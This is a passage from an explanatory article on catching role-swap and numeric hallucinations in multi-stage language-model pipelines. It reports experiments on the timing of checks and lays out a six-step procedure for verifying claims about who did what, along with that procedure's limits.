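The errors became harder to detect because they changed form. A wrong cost figure became a wrong percentage increase, and then a sentence about a company's cost problems. A role swap could change in the same way. The wrong statement "Brent sued Harlow" might become "Brent's claim against Harlow", and the final report might call Brent an aggressive litigant. The report may then contain no statement about who sued whom for a check to compare with the source.

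These percentages apply to altered numbers and to a judge without the source. Many altered numbers look odd by themselves, such as a percentage that is far too high, but "Brent sued Harlow" looks as normal as the correct sentence. A judge without the source would probably do much worse on this kind of error, even at the first stage.

In another experiment, Singh and Pawar replaced the judge with a program that compares numbers. With one check at the end, 58.4% of the altered figures remained in the final report, compared with 16.2% when the program checked after each of the first three stages. The first check caught 75.4% of the altered figures, and all three together caught only 76.9%.

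The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of timing, because the earlier checks passed corrections on to later stages, while the final check could only report errors. Even then, when a check removed a wrong figure, the next model failed to include the right one about a third of the time. In a system with several stages, it still makes sense to check claims about who did what as soon as a model has extracted them, while each one is a short statement with a source sentence beside it.

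### A procedure that combines checks

No single check handles every role error, but their strengths differ enough to make a combination worthwhile. A developer could set one up like this:

1. **Write out each claim in full.** Replace pronouns and add any subject that appears only in the question or a heading, so that "Sued Brent" under the heading "Meyer" becomes "Meyer sued Brent".
2. **Pick out the claims that say who did what.** These get the strict checks below. Limiting the checks to these claims also limits the number of false alarms.
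3. **Check the parties.** Confirm that the cited passage is about the person or company in the claim, using the document's title and the text before the passage. This is where the system should notice a second Harlow.
4. **Test the claim and its reverse.** Ask a judge separately whether the source supports "Brent sued Harlow" and whether it supports "Harlow sued Brent". The claim passes only if the judge accepts it and rejects the reverse.
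5. **Ask an open question.** Give a different model the passage without the answer, ask who sued whom, and compare the reply with the claim.
6. **Show the source when the checks disagree.** Display the source sentence in place of the claim, or send the answer to a person.

The fourth step makes up for a judge that is not very sensitive to word order. Such a judge would accept both versions of the claim, so the system would flag it. The step needs exceptions for verbs like "met" and for parties that sued each other. It also doubles the number of calls, but at GPT-6 Sol's price in the study by Liu and colleagues, two calls cost less than one cent.

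The fifth step uses a different model because two checks help most when they miss different errors. If each check misses 20% of swaps independently, only 4% get past both. If the second check misses half of the swaps that the first one missed, 10% get past both. A second check also adds false alarms, so two checks that each flag 5% of correct claims will together flag nearly 10% if their false alarms are independent.

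The last step shows the source sentence because current models can often tell that a text contains a hallucination but have limited ability to find the exact words and correct them (Qiu and colleagues, November 2026).

Before relying on the procedure, the developer should test it on the company's own documents, using a mix of correct and reversed claims, and measure the share of reversed claims it catches. Published results mostly lack this figure.

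Some errors would still get through. If the first step fills in the wrong name, the later steps will check the wrong claim. If the second step overlooks a role that the answer only implies, as in "the plaintiff, Brent", that role will go unchecked. A comparison that ignores the outer verb will also accept an allegation as fact, because a source that says "Harlow alleged that Brent hid losses" does contain the relation hid(Brent, losses).

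The procedure also depends on the passages the search returned. If a user asks about this year's lawsuit and the search finds only a passage about one from five years ago, in which Brent did sue Harlow, the answer "Brent sued Harlow" may pass every check. A wrong answer may also pass if a model replaced "she" with the wrong name in the passage before indexing. And if the reporter mixed up the parties, "Brent sued Harlow" will pass because it matches the report.
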